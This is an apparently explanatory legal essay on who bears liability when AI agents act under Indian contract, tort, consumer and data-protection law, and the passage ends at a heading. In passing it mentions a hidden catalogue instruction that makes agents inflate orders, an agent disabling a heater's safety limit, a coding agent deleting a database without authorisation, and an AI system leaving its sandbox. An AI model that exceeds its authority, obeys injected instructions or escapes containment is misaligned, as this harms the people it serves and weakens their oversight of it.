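The online shop has a second agent, which buys its packing boxes. Its instructions allow it to spend up to 500,000 rupees (5 lakh), enough for 10,000 boxes. It misreads a stock report and orders 100,000 boxes for 5 million rupees (50 lakh) from a wholesaler, which accepts. If the wholesaler didn't know about the limit and had no reason to suspect a mistake, an Indian court would probably hold the shop to the order. But the legal argument would differ from the one for a human buyer, because software is not legally an agent.

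### Why software is not an agent in law

Press coverage of DSCI's guide, including Rediff's report, doesn't mention whether the guide relies on agency law. *The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, as published by India Code, defines an agent in section 182 as "a person employed to do any act for another", the principal, or to deal with outsiders on the principal's behalf. Software doesn't meet this definition because it isn't a person in law, but a company is, so an integrator could be the shop's agent.

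Legal60's *Agentic AI Practical Approaches to Liability under Indian Law* gives a different reason, that an agent must be an adult of sound mind. This overstates section 184, which sets that condition only for an agent's responsibility to the principal. Towards outsiders, "any person may become an agent". A shopkeeper's 16-year-old son can therefore place an order that binds the shopkeeper, although the shopkeeper cannot hold him responsible under the Act for handling it badly. If software were barred only because it lacks a sound mind, a company might one day argue that a capable enough system had one. But however capable the software becomes, only a change in the law could make it a legal person.

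A spending limit in the software's instructions is a technical setting and grants no legal authority. The software also has no legal duties to the shop. Under section 211, a human buyer who ignores an instruction must compensate for the resulting loss, and section 212 requires the buyer to use reasonable diligence. Under section 235, someone who falsely claims to be an agent may have to compensate the person he misled. The shop cannot use these rules against a program, which has no money and cannot be sued. It can only pursue the people and companies behind the program, such as a vendor that promised the spending limit would work.

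None of this frees the shop from the order. If the software is not a separate person, the shop is the only possible buyer. Under section 3 of the Contract Act, a party can make an offer through any act that "has the effect of communicating it". Connecting a purchasing system to a wholesaler and leaving it switched on is arguably such an act. A court could then treat the software as a tool, like an order form that the shop filled in wrongly.

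### An order that no person wrote

The Information Technology Act 2000 supports this approach. Section 10A, added by *The Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008* (The Gazette of India, 2009), prevents a party from escaping a contract "solely" because the offer or acceptance was electronic (Indian Kanoon, *Section 10A in The Information Technology Act, 2000*). The shop therefore cannot refuse to pay just because its order existed only as data. But it can still raise any other objection, and section 10A doesn't settle whose contract it is.

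Section 11 is more useful to the wholesaler because it determines who counts as the sender of an electronic message. In The Gazette of India's *The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), the sender is the "originator", a person who sends a message or causes someone or something else to send it. Under section 11, also reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 11 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, a message counts as the originator's if it was sent by the originator, a person with authority to act for the originator, or a system "programmed by or on behalf of the originator to operate automatically".

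The requirement of authority applies only to messages sent by a person. A message from an automatic system is attributed to the party on whose behalf the system was programmed. On that wording, an order for 5 million rupees placed by the shop's system is the shop's message, even though the shop set a limit of 500,000.

The shop could argue that nobody "programmed" its agent in the sense legislators meant in 2000. In an older system, somebody might have written a rule to reorder boxes whenever stock fell below 1,000, but a language model's behaviour depends largely on training by a model provider that doesn't know the shop. The wholesaler can answer that section 11 requires someone to have programmed the system to run automatically, not to have programmed each message. That answer seems stronger if the shop or its integrator wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the ordering account.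 It is weaker if a vendor built the agent as a finished service for the whole market, and weaker still if the vendor switched on purchasing in an update without telling the shop.

Indian courts may have had few chances to settle such points. Indian Kanoon, a legal database, lists only 35 documents that cite section 11 and 16 that cite section 10A, though these provisions cover most electronic commerce.

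The shop also has very little time to withdraw its order. Under sections 4 and 5 of the Contract Act, it can do so only until the wholesaler has sent an acceptance it can no longer stop. Section 13 of the Information Technology Act treats an electronic message as sent once it enters a computer system outside the sender's control. An automated wholesaler can send such an acceptance in less than a second.

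The shop can state under section 12 that its order binds it only once it receives an acknowledgment. This adds little protection, because the wholesaler's system can send the acknowledgment automatically. The shop would do better to agree with the wholesaler in advance that a named employee must confirm any order above 500,000 rupees.

### Does the spending limit protect the shop?

If a human buyer had placed the order, the shop would first rely on section 228 of the Contract Act, which lets a principal reject a whole purchase if the authorised part cannot be separated from the rest. In the section's illustration, a man authorises another to buy 500 sheep, and he may reject the whole purchase because the buyer bought 500 sheep and 200 lambs for a single price. Under section 227, the principal must accept the authorised part if it can be separated. If the wholesaler had priced the boxes in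 ten lots of 10,000, the shop might have to take one lot and could refuse the other nine.

The wholesaler would reply with section 237, which covers apparent authority. A principal must honour an agent's unauthorised act if the principal's own words or conduct led an outsider to believe that the agent had permission. In the illustration in India Code, an owner gives an agent goods to sell and privately sets a minimum price. If the agent sells them for less to a buyer who doesn't know about the minimum, the owner is bound by the sale. The shop's spending limit is very similar to that minimum price. If the shop opened a trade account for its purchasing system and paid for earlier orders without complaint, the wholesaler had good reason to believe the next order was authorised.

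Both arguments have the same difficulty, because these sections are written for agents, and an agent must be a person. A court that read them strictly would not let the wholesaler rely on apparent authority, but it also would not let the shop argue that its agent exceeded its authority. The strict reading is no better for the shop, because it would be left with an order that section 11 treats as the shop's own message. A court might prefer to apply the agency rules by analogy, since they at least take account of what the wholesaler knew.

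| What happened | Must the shop pay? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler had filled orders of this size before and knew of no limit | Probably | The order looked ordinary |
| The shop had told the wholesaler about the limit in writing | Probably not | The wholesaler knew the shop did not want such an order |
| The order was ten times larger than any before it, and nobody at the wholesaler checked | Uncertain | A careful seller might have asked |
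| The wholesaler hid an instruction in its catalogue that made AI agents inflate their orders | Almost certainly not | Fraud allows the shop to cancel |
| The shop learned of the mistake and then resold the boxes | Yes | Its conduct confirmed the order |

Reselling the boxes would be ratification, the approval of an unauthorised act afterwards. Under section 199, ratification applies to the whole transaction, so the shop could not keep the cheapest 10,000 boxes and return the rest. But section 198 requires knowledge of the facts, so warehouse staff who unpack a delivery without knowing about the mistake would not normally ratify it.

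The uncertain case is likely to be common, since an agent's worst mistakes will often look odd to the seller. Section 237 does not expressly require enquiries, and the buyer in its illustration simply did not know of the private instructions. Still, a court would probably be reluctant to protect a belief that no sensible seller could have held. IMDA, discussing unforeseeable behaviour by agents, lists the reasonableness of relying on the agent among the factors that may determine who bears a loss. Another factor, according to Rahmat Lim's *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents*, is whether risks are allocated in line with benefits. This factor favours the wholesaler, because the shop saves a buyer's salary and could fairly bear an occasional bad order in return.

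Telling suppliers about the limit protects the shop from one huge order but not from several smaller ones. If the agent orders 10,000 boxes from each of ten wholesalers, every order is within the limit and no seller has reason to object. To prevent this, the shop would need a cap on total spending in its payment system, outside the agent's control.

### Does the law of mistake help?

The shop's most natural argument is that the order was a mistake. Section 22 of the Contract Act largely rules this out, because one party's mistake of fact does not by itself let that party cancel. Section 20 makes an agreement void when both parties are mistaken about an essential fact, but the wholesaler was not mistaken, since it had 100,000 boxes and was willing to sell them.

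Singapore's law is more generous to the mistaken party in one respect. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article in the Singapore Law Review, a contract there is void at common law if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. In India, the shop would need a different argument to rely on the wholesaler's knowledge. Under section 13, parties consent when they agree "upon the same thing in the same sense", and the shop could argue that they never did so if the wholesaler knew the shop wanted only 10,000 boxes.

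Fraud would be harder to prove, since silence is not usually fraud under section 17. One of the section's illustrations allows a trader to keep quiet about a price change that would affect the other side's willingness to buy. A wholesaler that only suspects a mistake may therefore be able to say nothing. It takes a much greater risk if it tells the shop that the quantity matches previous orders when it doesn't.

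If software also handles the wholesaler's sales, it isn't obvious whose knowledge counts. The leading decision on this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded through an algorithm. After a fault in the exchange's software, B2C2's algorithm sold the currency Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades without B2C2's consent. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges upheld the finding that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades.

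B2C2's algorithm was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the majority looked at what the programmer knew because such an algorithm generally does only what it is programmed to do. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* describes the test as whether the programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would accept the algorithm's offer, and acted to take advantage of that. The court considered the programmer's knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was formed.

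B2C2's programmer had no actual knowledge of a mistake, according to Asia Law Network. The court also held that the mistake was about how the platform worked, and that this kind of mistake could not undo the trades.

Under this test, the shop would probably lose. Large retailers regularly buy 100,000 boxes, so someone who programs a checkout page to accept any quantity has no reason to think that only a confused customer would order that many. The result might differ if the wholesaler's programmer had set a price of 5,000 rupees a box for customers that appeared to be AI agents, expecting that only a malfunctioning agent would pay it.

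The test is harder to apply when the seller uses a language model, whose answers its developer cannot predict. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers whose state of mind is relevant when such a system makes a contract without a human involved. Suppose the wholesaler's sales agent writes in its log that the quantity is probably a typing error, then accepts the order, and no employee reads the log until the shop complains. Section 229 of the Contract Act treats a principal as having the information its agent obtains while doing the principal's business, but here too the agent would have to be a person.

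Jonathan Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, would have considered what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. That approach seems better suited to language models, because it doesn't require a court to identify a person's state of mind behind every message. The decision does not bind Indian courts, although they may find it persuasive. They would have to reconcile either approach with section 22, which is stricter about one-sided mistakes than Singapore's common law.

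### When a chatbot makes a false statement

A company can also be liable for what its software tells a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after the death of a grandmother. The airline's chatbot had suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

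In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Low, 2024). An Indian court would probably reach the same conclusion, since software is not a person under India's Contract Act.

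The decision does not bind Indian courts, and it has limited weight as a precedent even in Canada. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) described it as an incremental extension of earlier law on the use of pre-programmed tools.

The tribunal awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation rather than enforcing the chatbot's answer as a promise. As Lerners set out, the claim required a false statement, made carelessly, that caused Moffatt to lose money by relying on it. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence.

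Indian contract law could be more favourable to the customer. Under section 18, misrepresentation includes a false statement that the speaker's information does not justify, even if the speaker believes it. Section 19 lets the misled party cancel the contract or insist on being put in the position they would have been in if the statement had been true. A passenger in India might therefore claim the reduced fare without proving that the airline was careless.

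The airline's best defence would be an exception in section 19, which removes the right to cancel if the customer could have discovered the truth with ordinary diligence. Air Canada similarly pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted one part of the site more than another. That reasoning would help an Indian passenger, particularly if the chatbot had answered a direct question about the fare.

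An Indian airline might also argue that it never authorised the chatbot to discuss refunds. Section 238 protects a principal from an agent's misrepresentations on matters outside the agent's authority. But in the section's illustration, a buyer can cancel a purchase because of a false statement that the seller's agent had no permission to make. The agent's job was to sell the goods, and the statement helped to sell them. By the same reasoning, an airline that provides a chatbot to answer questions about fares would find it hard to disown the chatbot's wrong answers about them.

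## Who compensates people harmed by an AI agent?

A passenger misled by an airline's chatbot can rely on her contract with the airline. Someone who never dealt with the company usually claims negligence instead, arguing that the company failed to take reasonable care. Buyers can also use the product liability rules in India's consumer law.

Suppose the online shop's support agent can remotely change the settings on a heater the shop sells. A customer complains that her heater keeps switching off. The agent disables the temperature limit, the heater overheats, and the resulting fire does 600,000 rupees of damage to her flat and 150,000 rupees to her neighbour's. Since nobody can sue the agent, Legal60 expects Indian courts to look to the people and companies that developed or deployed it. In this case, they are the shop, its integrator and the model provider. The heater's manufacturer may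 also be at fault.

### What must the neighbour prove in negligence?

The neighbour bought nothing from the shop, so he would sue in negligence. He must prove duty, breach, causation and an actual loss. In an example from Menon and colleagues, a texting driver runs a red light and breaks another driver's arm. Every element is obvious in that case, but most are open to argument when an agent is involved.

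The shop probably owed the neighbour a duty, because anyone who controls a heater's temperature limit can foresee a fire that spreads to the next flat. The model provider sells a general-purpose model and may not know that a customer has connected it to heaters, so a court might find that the provider owed the neighbour no duty, or that its only duty was to warn its customers about known weaknesses. The type of loss also matters, because courts recognise a duty not to burn a stranger's property more readily than a duty to protect a stranger from purely financial loss.

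On breach, the shop will argue that it could not have predicted the agent's command. IMDA describes agents as acting in "potentially unforeseeable and uncontrollable ways", and Menon and colleagues argue that rules based on foresight fit badly with systems that keep learning after release. But a claimant usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A company that knows its agent is unpredictable has a stronger reason to keep it away from safety settings. The shop's argument would be stronger if it had tested the agent and limited its powers, and the failure was new to the industry. Many agents also don't learn by themselves. Their model changes only when the provider releases a new version, and a careful company can then retest the agent.

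Courts decide causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the breach. Menon and colleagues consider this exceptionally difficult for AI, because even developers cannot fully trace how an input led to an output. Their examples include loan refusals, where biased data, the model's design and wider social inequality may all have contributed. Causation is easier to prove in the heater case, because the agent's log shows the command and a simple block on safety settings would have stopped it, whatever led the model to send it. The neighbour can therefore prove that the shop's or the integrator's omission caused the fire without explaining how the model works.

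He would find it much harder to prove this against the model provider. Suppose the provider carelessly skipped safety training that would have cut these errors from 3 in 1,000 conversations to 2 in 1,000. Two-thirds of the errors would have happened anyway, so he can't show that the missing training probably caused this one. No single victim could win a claim over the missing training, even though it may have been well worth doing.

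The neighbour also needs the log, which is on the companies' machines. Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, if the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm and such accidents don't normally happen without carelessness. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". A heater that catches fire after a remote command might qualify. But when several companies share control of an agent, each can deny that it had enough control for the inference to apply.

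### Can a company be liable for software as it is for an employee?

Vicarious liability makes an employer automatically liable for its employees' carelessness at work. It would suit the neighbour, who would not have to examine how the shop tested or supervised its agent. But SCC Online, a legal publisher, reports a ruling that a claimant who sues only the employer must still prove that the employee was negligent. Software is neither an employee nor a person who can be careless, so a court that wanted to extend the rule would have to decide what reasonable care means for a program, perhaps by comparing it with a competent human in the same job or with similar agents.

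The rule does apply to the people behind the agent. If a shop employee carelessly gave the agent access to safety settings, the shop is liable for the mistake. If an employee of the integrator did so, the integrator is liable, but the shop usually isn't, because a company is not ordinarily liable for an independent contractor's negligence. The shop must still take care in choosing the integrator and in deciding what the agent may do.

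A fair argument for going further is that a shop that replaces ten support workers with an agent keeps the benefit of their work but is no longer automatically liable for mistakes in it. If a support worker had carelessly disabled the heater's limit, the neighbour would have had a simple claim against the shop. Because an agent did it, he has to prove that somebody was careless in setting up or supervising the agent. To remove this difference, a court would have to abandon the requirement that a person first did something wrong.

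### Why does strict liability reach so few agents?

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The classic example is the nineteenth-century English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, which makes a person pay if something dangerous they brought onto their land escapes and does damage. The rule covers only unusual uses of land, so it would not apply to a heater in a flat. It also has exceptions, such as when a stranger caused the escape or the injured person had consented to the danger. A court would have to extend the rule far beyond land to cover a program that moves between computers, though the word "escape" may invite comparison with the OpenAI system that left its sandbox in July 2026.

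Indian law is stricter than English law for dangerous industries. In December 1985 oleum gas escaped from a Delhi plant owned by Shriram, a chemicals and fertiliser business. In *M.C. Mehta and Anr. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1986, often cited as 1987), the Supreme Court of India held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity is absolutely liable for the resulting harm, however careful it was. None of the exceptions in *Rylands* apply, according to the passage quoted in Legal Wires' *Case Study* (2022). So if a hacker tricked an AI agent into releasing gas from such a plant, the owner could not escape liability by blaming the hacker.

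The Court's reasons could apply to some AI companies. It held that an enterprise that profits from a dangerous activity should treat the cost of accidents as an overhead, and that only the enterprise has the resources to discover the hazards and guard against them. A company that runs a powerful agent whose workings outsiders can't inspect is in much the same position. The Court also said it was willing to develop new principles for new dangers without waiting for English courts.

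The rule of absolute liability was made for industries that threaten the health and safety of their workers and of people living nearby. An agent that issues refunds is not dangerous in this sense. One that controls thousands of heaters is closer, but the danger is probably still too unlike a toxic gas leak for the rule to apply. If an agent operates the valves in a chemical plant, the rule applies because the plant is dangerous, just as it would with a human operator. The rule therefore protects people from some of the worst accidents an agent could cause, but it adds very little for customers of shops, banks and airlines.

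A court that extended the rule would also have to decide how much an AI company should pay. In *M.C. Mehta*, the Supreme Court tied compensation to the size and capacity of the enterprise so that the award would deter future harm. Under that approach, a large technology company could owe more than a startup for the same harm.

### Recovering the whole loss from one company

For most people harmed by AI agents, negligence is the main basis for a claim outside contract and consumer law, and several companies may have been negligent at once. When the negligence of two or more parties combines to cause a single harm, Indian courts call it composite negligence, and the injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of them.

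The Supreme Court set out the rule in *Khenyei v. New India Assurance Co. Ltd. & Ors* (2015), a case about a collision between a bus and a trailer-truck. The truck's driver was two-thirds to blame and the bus driver one-third. New India Assurance insured only the bus, and the High Court had excused it from paying the truck's two-thirds. The Supreme Court reversed this, holding that the injured people could collect everything from the bus's insurer, which could then recover two-thirds from the truck's owner. That October, the Court followed *Khenyei* in another road accident case, *Kamlesh & Ors. v. Attar Singh & Ors* (2015).

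Although these cases involved road accidents, the Court relied on general tort textbooks, and its reasoning should apply to the heater fire. Suppose a court finds the integrator 50 per cent to blame, the heater's manufacturer 30 per cent and the shop 20 per cent. The neighbour can collect all 150,000 rupees from the shop, which can then claim 75,000 from the integrator and 45,000 from the manufacturer. If the integrator is bankrupt, the shop's final cost rises from 30,000 to 105,000 rupees, but the neighbour is still paid in full.

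This is good support for DSCI's argument against choosing one liable party, because none of the three companies can avoid paying the neighbour by blaming the others. The press coverage does not mention *Khenyei*, but the case largely provides a reason, missing from the coverage, to expect that somebody will pay the injured person before the companies settle their own dispute.

DSCI's "proportionate" approach to liability is consistent with the Supreme Court's ruling in *Khenyei* if companies divide the loss among themselves after the victim has recovered, but contradicts it if each company owes the victim only its own share. According to a textbook that the Court quoted, English professional bodies campaigned for the second rule because a solvent defendant, such as an auditor who failed to discover a fraud, may pay for a whole loss in which it played a small part. Their complaint is valid,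 since the shop in the example pays 70 per cent of the loss for 20 per cent of the blame. But if each company owed only its own share, the neighbour would lose 75,000 rupees because the integrator is bankrupt, even though he had no part in choosing it. The English Law Commission, which investigated the question in 1996, also preferred to keep England's existing law.

The rule covers only careless companies, so if the shop took reasonable care, it owes the neighbour nothing in negligence and he has to claim against a company that didn't. A victim's own carelessness can also reduce the compensation. If the customer ignored a smoke alarm and a court put 10 per cent of the blame on her, her claim would fall from 600,000 to 540,000 rupees. It is less certain that she could collect all of that from one company, because the Court quoted an earlier decision that composite negligence does not apply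 where the injured person is partly at fault.

If all the careless companies are parties to the neighbour's case and the evidence is good enough, the court can decide each company's share, and the company that pays can recover from the others when the court enforces its judgment. If he sues only the shop, the shop has to bring a separate case to recover from the others, so it should keep the agent's logs even after it has paid him.

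Menon and colleagues based their criticism of Indian law on statutes and excluded judge-made tort law, the source of the *Khenyei* rule. Their criticism is therefore more serious for claims that depend on a statute.

### What can a consumer claim?

Because the customer bought the heater, she can, unlike her neighbour, bring a product liability claim under *The Consumer Protection Act, 2019* (2019). She can claim against a manufacturer, a seller or a "product service provider", which means a company that provides a service relating to the product. She would file the claim with a consumer commission, normally within two years. A registered consumer association can also bring a complaint, which could help with the cost of a technical expert.

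Against a manufacturer, she has to prove one of several faults, such as a defective design, a broken express warranty or inadequate warnings, and connect it to her harm. Menon and colleagues describe this as strict liability. The wording is a little less clear, because section 84 expressly makes lack of negligence irrelevant only to "making the express warranty". But the other grounds don't mention negligence, so their reading seems right. The grounds against sellers and service providers are different, and some depend on carelessness. In the heater case, the arguments might run as follows.

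| Company | Likely role under the Act | The customer's argument | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater's manufacturer | Manufacturer | A safe design would not let a remote command disable the limit | The shop's agent caused the fire |
| Shop | Seller, perhaps also service provider | Its agent altered the heater, and this was the substantial factor in the fire | It provided support free of charge, and the Act excludes free services |
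| Integrator | Perhaps service provider | It connected the agent to the heater's controls without a check | It worked for the shop and provided no service for her heater |
| Model provider | Perhaps manufacturer of a part | The model's design was defective | A model is not a product, and it warned the integrator about misuse |

The shop might also rely on section 87, which bars a claim against a seller if the product was altered at the time of the harm. Read literally, the section would let the shop use its own agent's mistake as a defence. A court would be unlikely to accept that, because section 86 makes sellers liable for harm caused by their own alterations.

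Section 86 also makes the seller liable in the manufacturer's place if the manufacturer is unknown or an Indian order can't be enforced against it. The customer would not have to pursue a foreign heater company abroad. This is close to a rule about who pays first, but it covers only products the seller sold, and a shop that uses a foreign company's model to answer questions has not sold the customer the model.

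#### Is software a product?

The Parliament of India defined a product as an article, goods, a substance or raw material "which may be in gaseous, liquid, or solid state", with intrinsic value and capable of delivery. Software is none of these, although a claimant could argue that "may be" only introduces examples. The Act's definition of "design" refers to physical and material characteristics, which suggests that legislators had objects in mind, but its definition of e-commerce mentions "digital products", so they knew these existed. Mehrotra and Sharma (2025), in *Addressing Product and Service Liability Concerns in Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that Indian law is unclear on whether AI is a product or a service.

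Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, a working paper from CeRAI at IIT Madras, they think the definitions are probably wide enough to cover AI models and applications. But they stop quoting the definition of "product" just before the words about physical state, which are the main obstacle to that reading.

Whether software counts as a product matters less when an agent acts on an ordinary product. The heater is plainly a product, so the customer can sue its manufacturer and the shop whatever a court decides about software. The question matters a great deal for a claim against the model provider, or when an agent sold as an online service does the harm by itself, because product liability requires a defective product. If the agent is only a service, the customer can complain under this Act that the service was deficient, but probably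 only against the company that supplied it to her, not against companies further up the value chain.

#### Which losses and which people does the Act leave out?

Product liability covers injury, illness, death, damage to other property, and any accompanying distress, but not commercial or economic loss. The customer whose 30,000-rupee refund went to an impostor therefore has no product liability claim. She can instead complain of deficiency in the shop's service, which covers negligent acts that cause a consumer loss. Kumar and colleagues also classify a chatbot's false information about a refund policy as a deficiency in service.

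Most business buyers cannot claim under the Act, because a person who buys goods or uses a service for a commercial purpose is not a consumer. A shop therefore cannot use the Act against the vendor of its agent. The Act makes an exception for goods that people use only to earn a living through self-employment, such as a tailor's sewing machine. The exception mentions only goods, so it may not cover a tailor who subscribes to a bookkeeping agent.

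This exclusion undermines one of Kumar and colleagues' examples of harm the Act may cover, in which a coding agent deletes a database without authorisation. They discuss the PocketOS incident as a real case. But PocketOS used its coding agent for business, and the car rental companies used PocketOS's software for business, so none of them would normally be consumers. They would have to rely on their contracts or on negligence.

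People who use a free AI service are also outside the Act. The neighbour is outside it too, because he neither bought the heater nor used it with the customer's approval. He can still claim for negligence, because section 100 preserves rights under other laws.

### What did the IIT Madras paper find missing?

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the Act "seems adequate" for consumer-facing AI, but has gaps. The gap they discuss most is that the Act's roles poorly fit the companies that build AI. In their reading, data providers and model developers could be manufacturers, a company that fine-tunes a model could be a seller or a service provider, and a company that only uses the tuned model would be a service provider. The Act would then cover all of them, but applying it depends on a court being able to separate what each contributed.

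The paper gives the example of a hospital whose AI tool classifies a patient's cancer as benign. The developer of the algorithm, the company that built it into a medical device, the hospital that relied on it and the supplier of unrepresentative training images may all be responsible to different degrees. The paper finds no framework in the Act for dividing responsibility among them. It suggests looking at a doctrine in American law that makes every party in the chain of distribution liable to the consumer.

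This gap is more of a problem for the companies than for the patient. Under *Khenyei*, which the paper does not discuss, she can recover full compensation from any company whose negligence contributed to her harm. Menon and colleagues report that courts applying the Consumer Protection Act have held sellers and manufacturers jointly and severally liable, so each owes the consumer the full amount. How the companies would divide the compensation among themselves remains unsettled, as does whether a commission would treat a data supplier as a manufacturer.

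The paper is more persuasive on the difficulty of proving that a chatbot's replies led a person to harm himself. One possible approach is to examine the system's design, as a California jury did in a social media case. The claimant argued that features such as autoplay were designed to keep her using the apps, and that this harmed her mental health. The jury awarded her 6 million dollars and found Meta 70 per cent responsible and Google 30 per cent, according to ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026). Kumar and colleagues caution that Indian law focuses more on how companies sell consumer products and whether those products perform. But section 84 lists defective design as a ground for liability, so an Indian consumer could at least make a similar argument.

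Deciding which designs are defective would be hard. The paper cites research that treats hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements, as a feature of their design. If hallucination alone were a defect, every language model would be defective. Mehrotra and Sharma recommend a risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. A support agent that sometimes misstates a shop's opening hours might pass, but one that could disable a heater's safety limit based on a guess probably wouldn't.

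A complaint about missing warnings could also weaken over time. Under section 87, a manufacturer need not warn about a commonly known danger, and most people have now heard that AI makes mistakes. Fewer know that a hidden instruction in a document can take over an agent, so a warning about that would still be worth requiring.

These arguments are largely untested. Kumar and colleagues had seen no AI-related consumer cases in Indian courts by August 2026, and suggest this may be because enforcement bodies have limited technical capacity and consumer awareness is low. Companies may also quietly refund small losses, or many victims may have had no claim because they used free services. The paper recommends that the government's AI Safety Institute help consumer commissions build technical expertise. Section 66 already lets the commissions call on outside experts, but only in cases that involve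 the larger interest of consumers, and a claim over a single kitchen fire may not qualify.

### Does the safe harbour for online platforms apply?

A company facing any of these claims might try to rely on section 79 of the Information Technology Act, a safe harbour for services that carry or host other people's content. As reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), it protects an intermediary from liability for "any third party information, data, or communication link" that it makes available or hosts. The protection applies despite any other law, so a company that qualifies for it can defeat both negligence and consumer claims.

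The conditions are hard for an AI agent to meet. According to the text published by UNODC, the UN drugs and crime office, the service can qualify if it only provides access to a system that carries or stores other people's information. If it does more than that, it must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change its contents. In both cases, the company must also exercise due diligence and follow government guidelines.

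A chatbot that writes an answer does more than pass on someone else's words, because no third party wrote the sentence that the user relied on. Its provider could argue that the user started the exchange and that the model learned from other people's text, but that argument is weak for the same reason. The provider of an AI search tool has a better case when the tool reproduces a passage from a web page than when it writes its own summary of the page.

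The safe harbour fits even less well when an agent takes actions. When the support agent disabled the heater's limit, it started the transmission, chose the heater as the receiver and composed the command. The stolen refund is slightly different, since the forged receipt was third-party information. But the customer is complaining that the shop's agent sent her money to a stranger, and section 79 does not protect a company from liability for its own payments.

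A cloud company that only stores the shop's files has a much stronger claim to protection from liability for what those files contain. If it also runs the model that decides what to send to the heater, its protection as a host probably does not cover the model's decisions.

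## What do data, security and sector regulators require?

The heater's owner and her neighbour have to bring their own claims, but a regulator can act against a company even if nobody sues. India has no comprehensive AI statute, as Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya note in *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), so regulators rely on data protection law, cyber security law and rules for particular industries. Most of these put the duty on the user organisation, even if it bought the agent from somebody else.

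### Who is responsible for personal data?

Under section 8 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, the data fiduciary, which decides why and how to process personal data, must comply with the Act whatever its contracts say. It is also responsible for the processing that other companies, called data processors, do on its behalf. If the online shop's integrator leaves the customer database open to strangers, the Data Protection Board, which enforces the Act, would pursue the shop. A clause making the integrator responsible for security is no defence, but the shop can use it to recover money from the integrator.

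The Act leaves it to the shop to control its suppliers. The shop can use a processor only under a valid contract, and the government's November 2025 rules require that contract to provide for security safeguards.

The maximum penalties are high.

| Duty | Maximum penalty | How an agent might lead to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable security safeguards | 2.5 billion rupees (250 crore) | The shop leaves the agent's database key in public code |
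| Tell the Board and the affected people about a data breach | 2 billion rupees (200 crore) | The agent emails customer records to a stranger, and the shop tells nobody |
| Protect children's data | 2 billion rupees (200 crore) | A game's agent tracks children to target advertising |
| Meet the extra duties of a "significant" data fiduciary, which the government designates | 1.5 billion rupees (150 crore) | A large platform skips its impact assessment |
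| Comply with the rest of the Act | 500 million rupees (50 crore) | The agent uses delivery addresses for a purpose that customers never accepted |

The Board has to consider how serious a breach was, what the company did to limit the damage and whether the penalty is proportionate, so a small shop is unlikely to face the maximum.

The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. The provisions that create the Board took effect in November 2025. Those on consent managers, which help people give and withdraw consent, were due a year later, and the duties in the table are due to take effect in May 2027. The IT minister has spoken of shortening the timetable, so a company should check for amendments before relying on that date.

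Until those duties begin, customers can claim compensation under section 43A of the Information Technology Act if a company's careless security exposes sensitive personal data, such as passwords and bank details, and causes a loss. The section applies to any company that handles the data on a computer it controls, so a customer could claim directly against an integrator. The 2023 Act deletes section 43A, and penalties under that Act go to the state. Customers will get a stronger regulator but will have to claim compensation under negligence or consumer law.

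### Who is the data fiduciary when an agent chooses the data?

Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel. The shop's AI support agent reads her order, searches her old messages and finds one that mentions cancer treatment. It then puts everything into a summary for the courier and sends the summary to an online translation tool. No employee decided to use the health information or the tool.

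The Act defines a data fiduciary as the person who "determines the purpose and means" of processing, alone or with others. The agent can't be the fiduciary, because software is not a person. The shop determined the purpose, which was to deal with complaints. It is less obvious who determined the means, since the agent chose the messages and the tool while working. But the shop gave the agent access to those messages and let it choose. The Board would probably treat that as determining the means, because otherwise a company could avoid the Act by giving its software more freedom.

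A vendor might be a fiduciary too. If it designed the agent to search every old message and the shop couldn't turn this off, the vendor arguably determined part of the means of processing. The Act allows joint fiduciaries but has no rule for dividing duties between them. A model provider is a processor if it handles the messages only to answer the shop's requests. If it also trains its own models on them, it has its own purpose and is probably a fiduciary for the training.

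In the parcel case, the shop has probably broken the Act even though nobody intended harm. Consent covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose, and finding a customer's parcel doesn't require information about her illness. If the translation company processes data for the shop, the two also need a valid contract. The agent may not have made one, or it may have accepted terms that the shop would have refused. The shop could prevent much of this by blocking the agent from sending data to destinations that an employee hasn't approved.

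### What must a company report to CERT-In?

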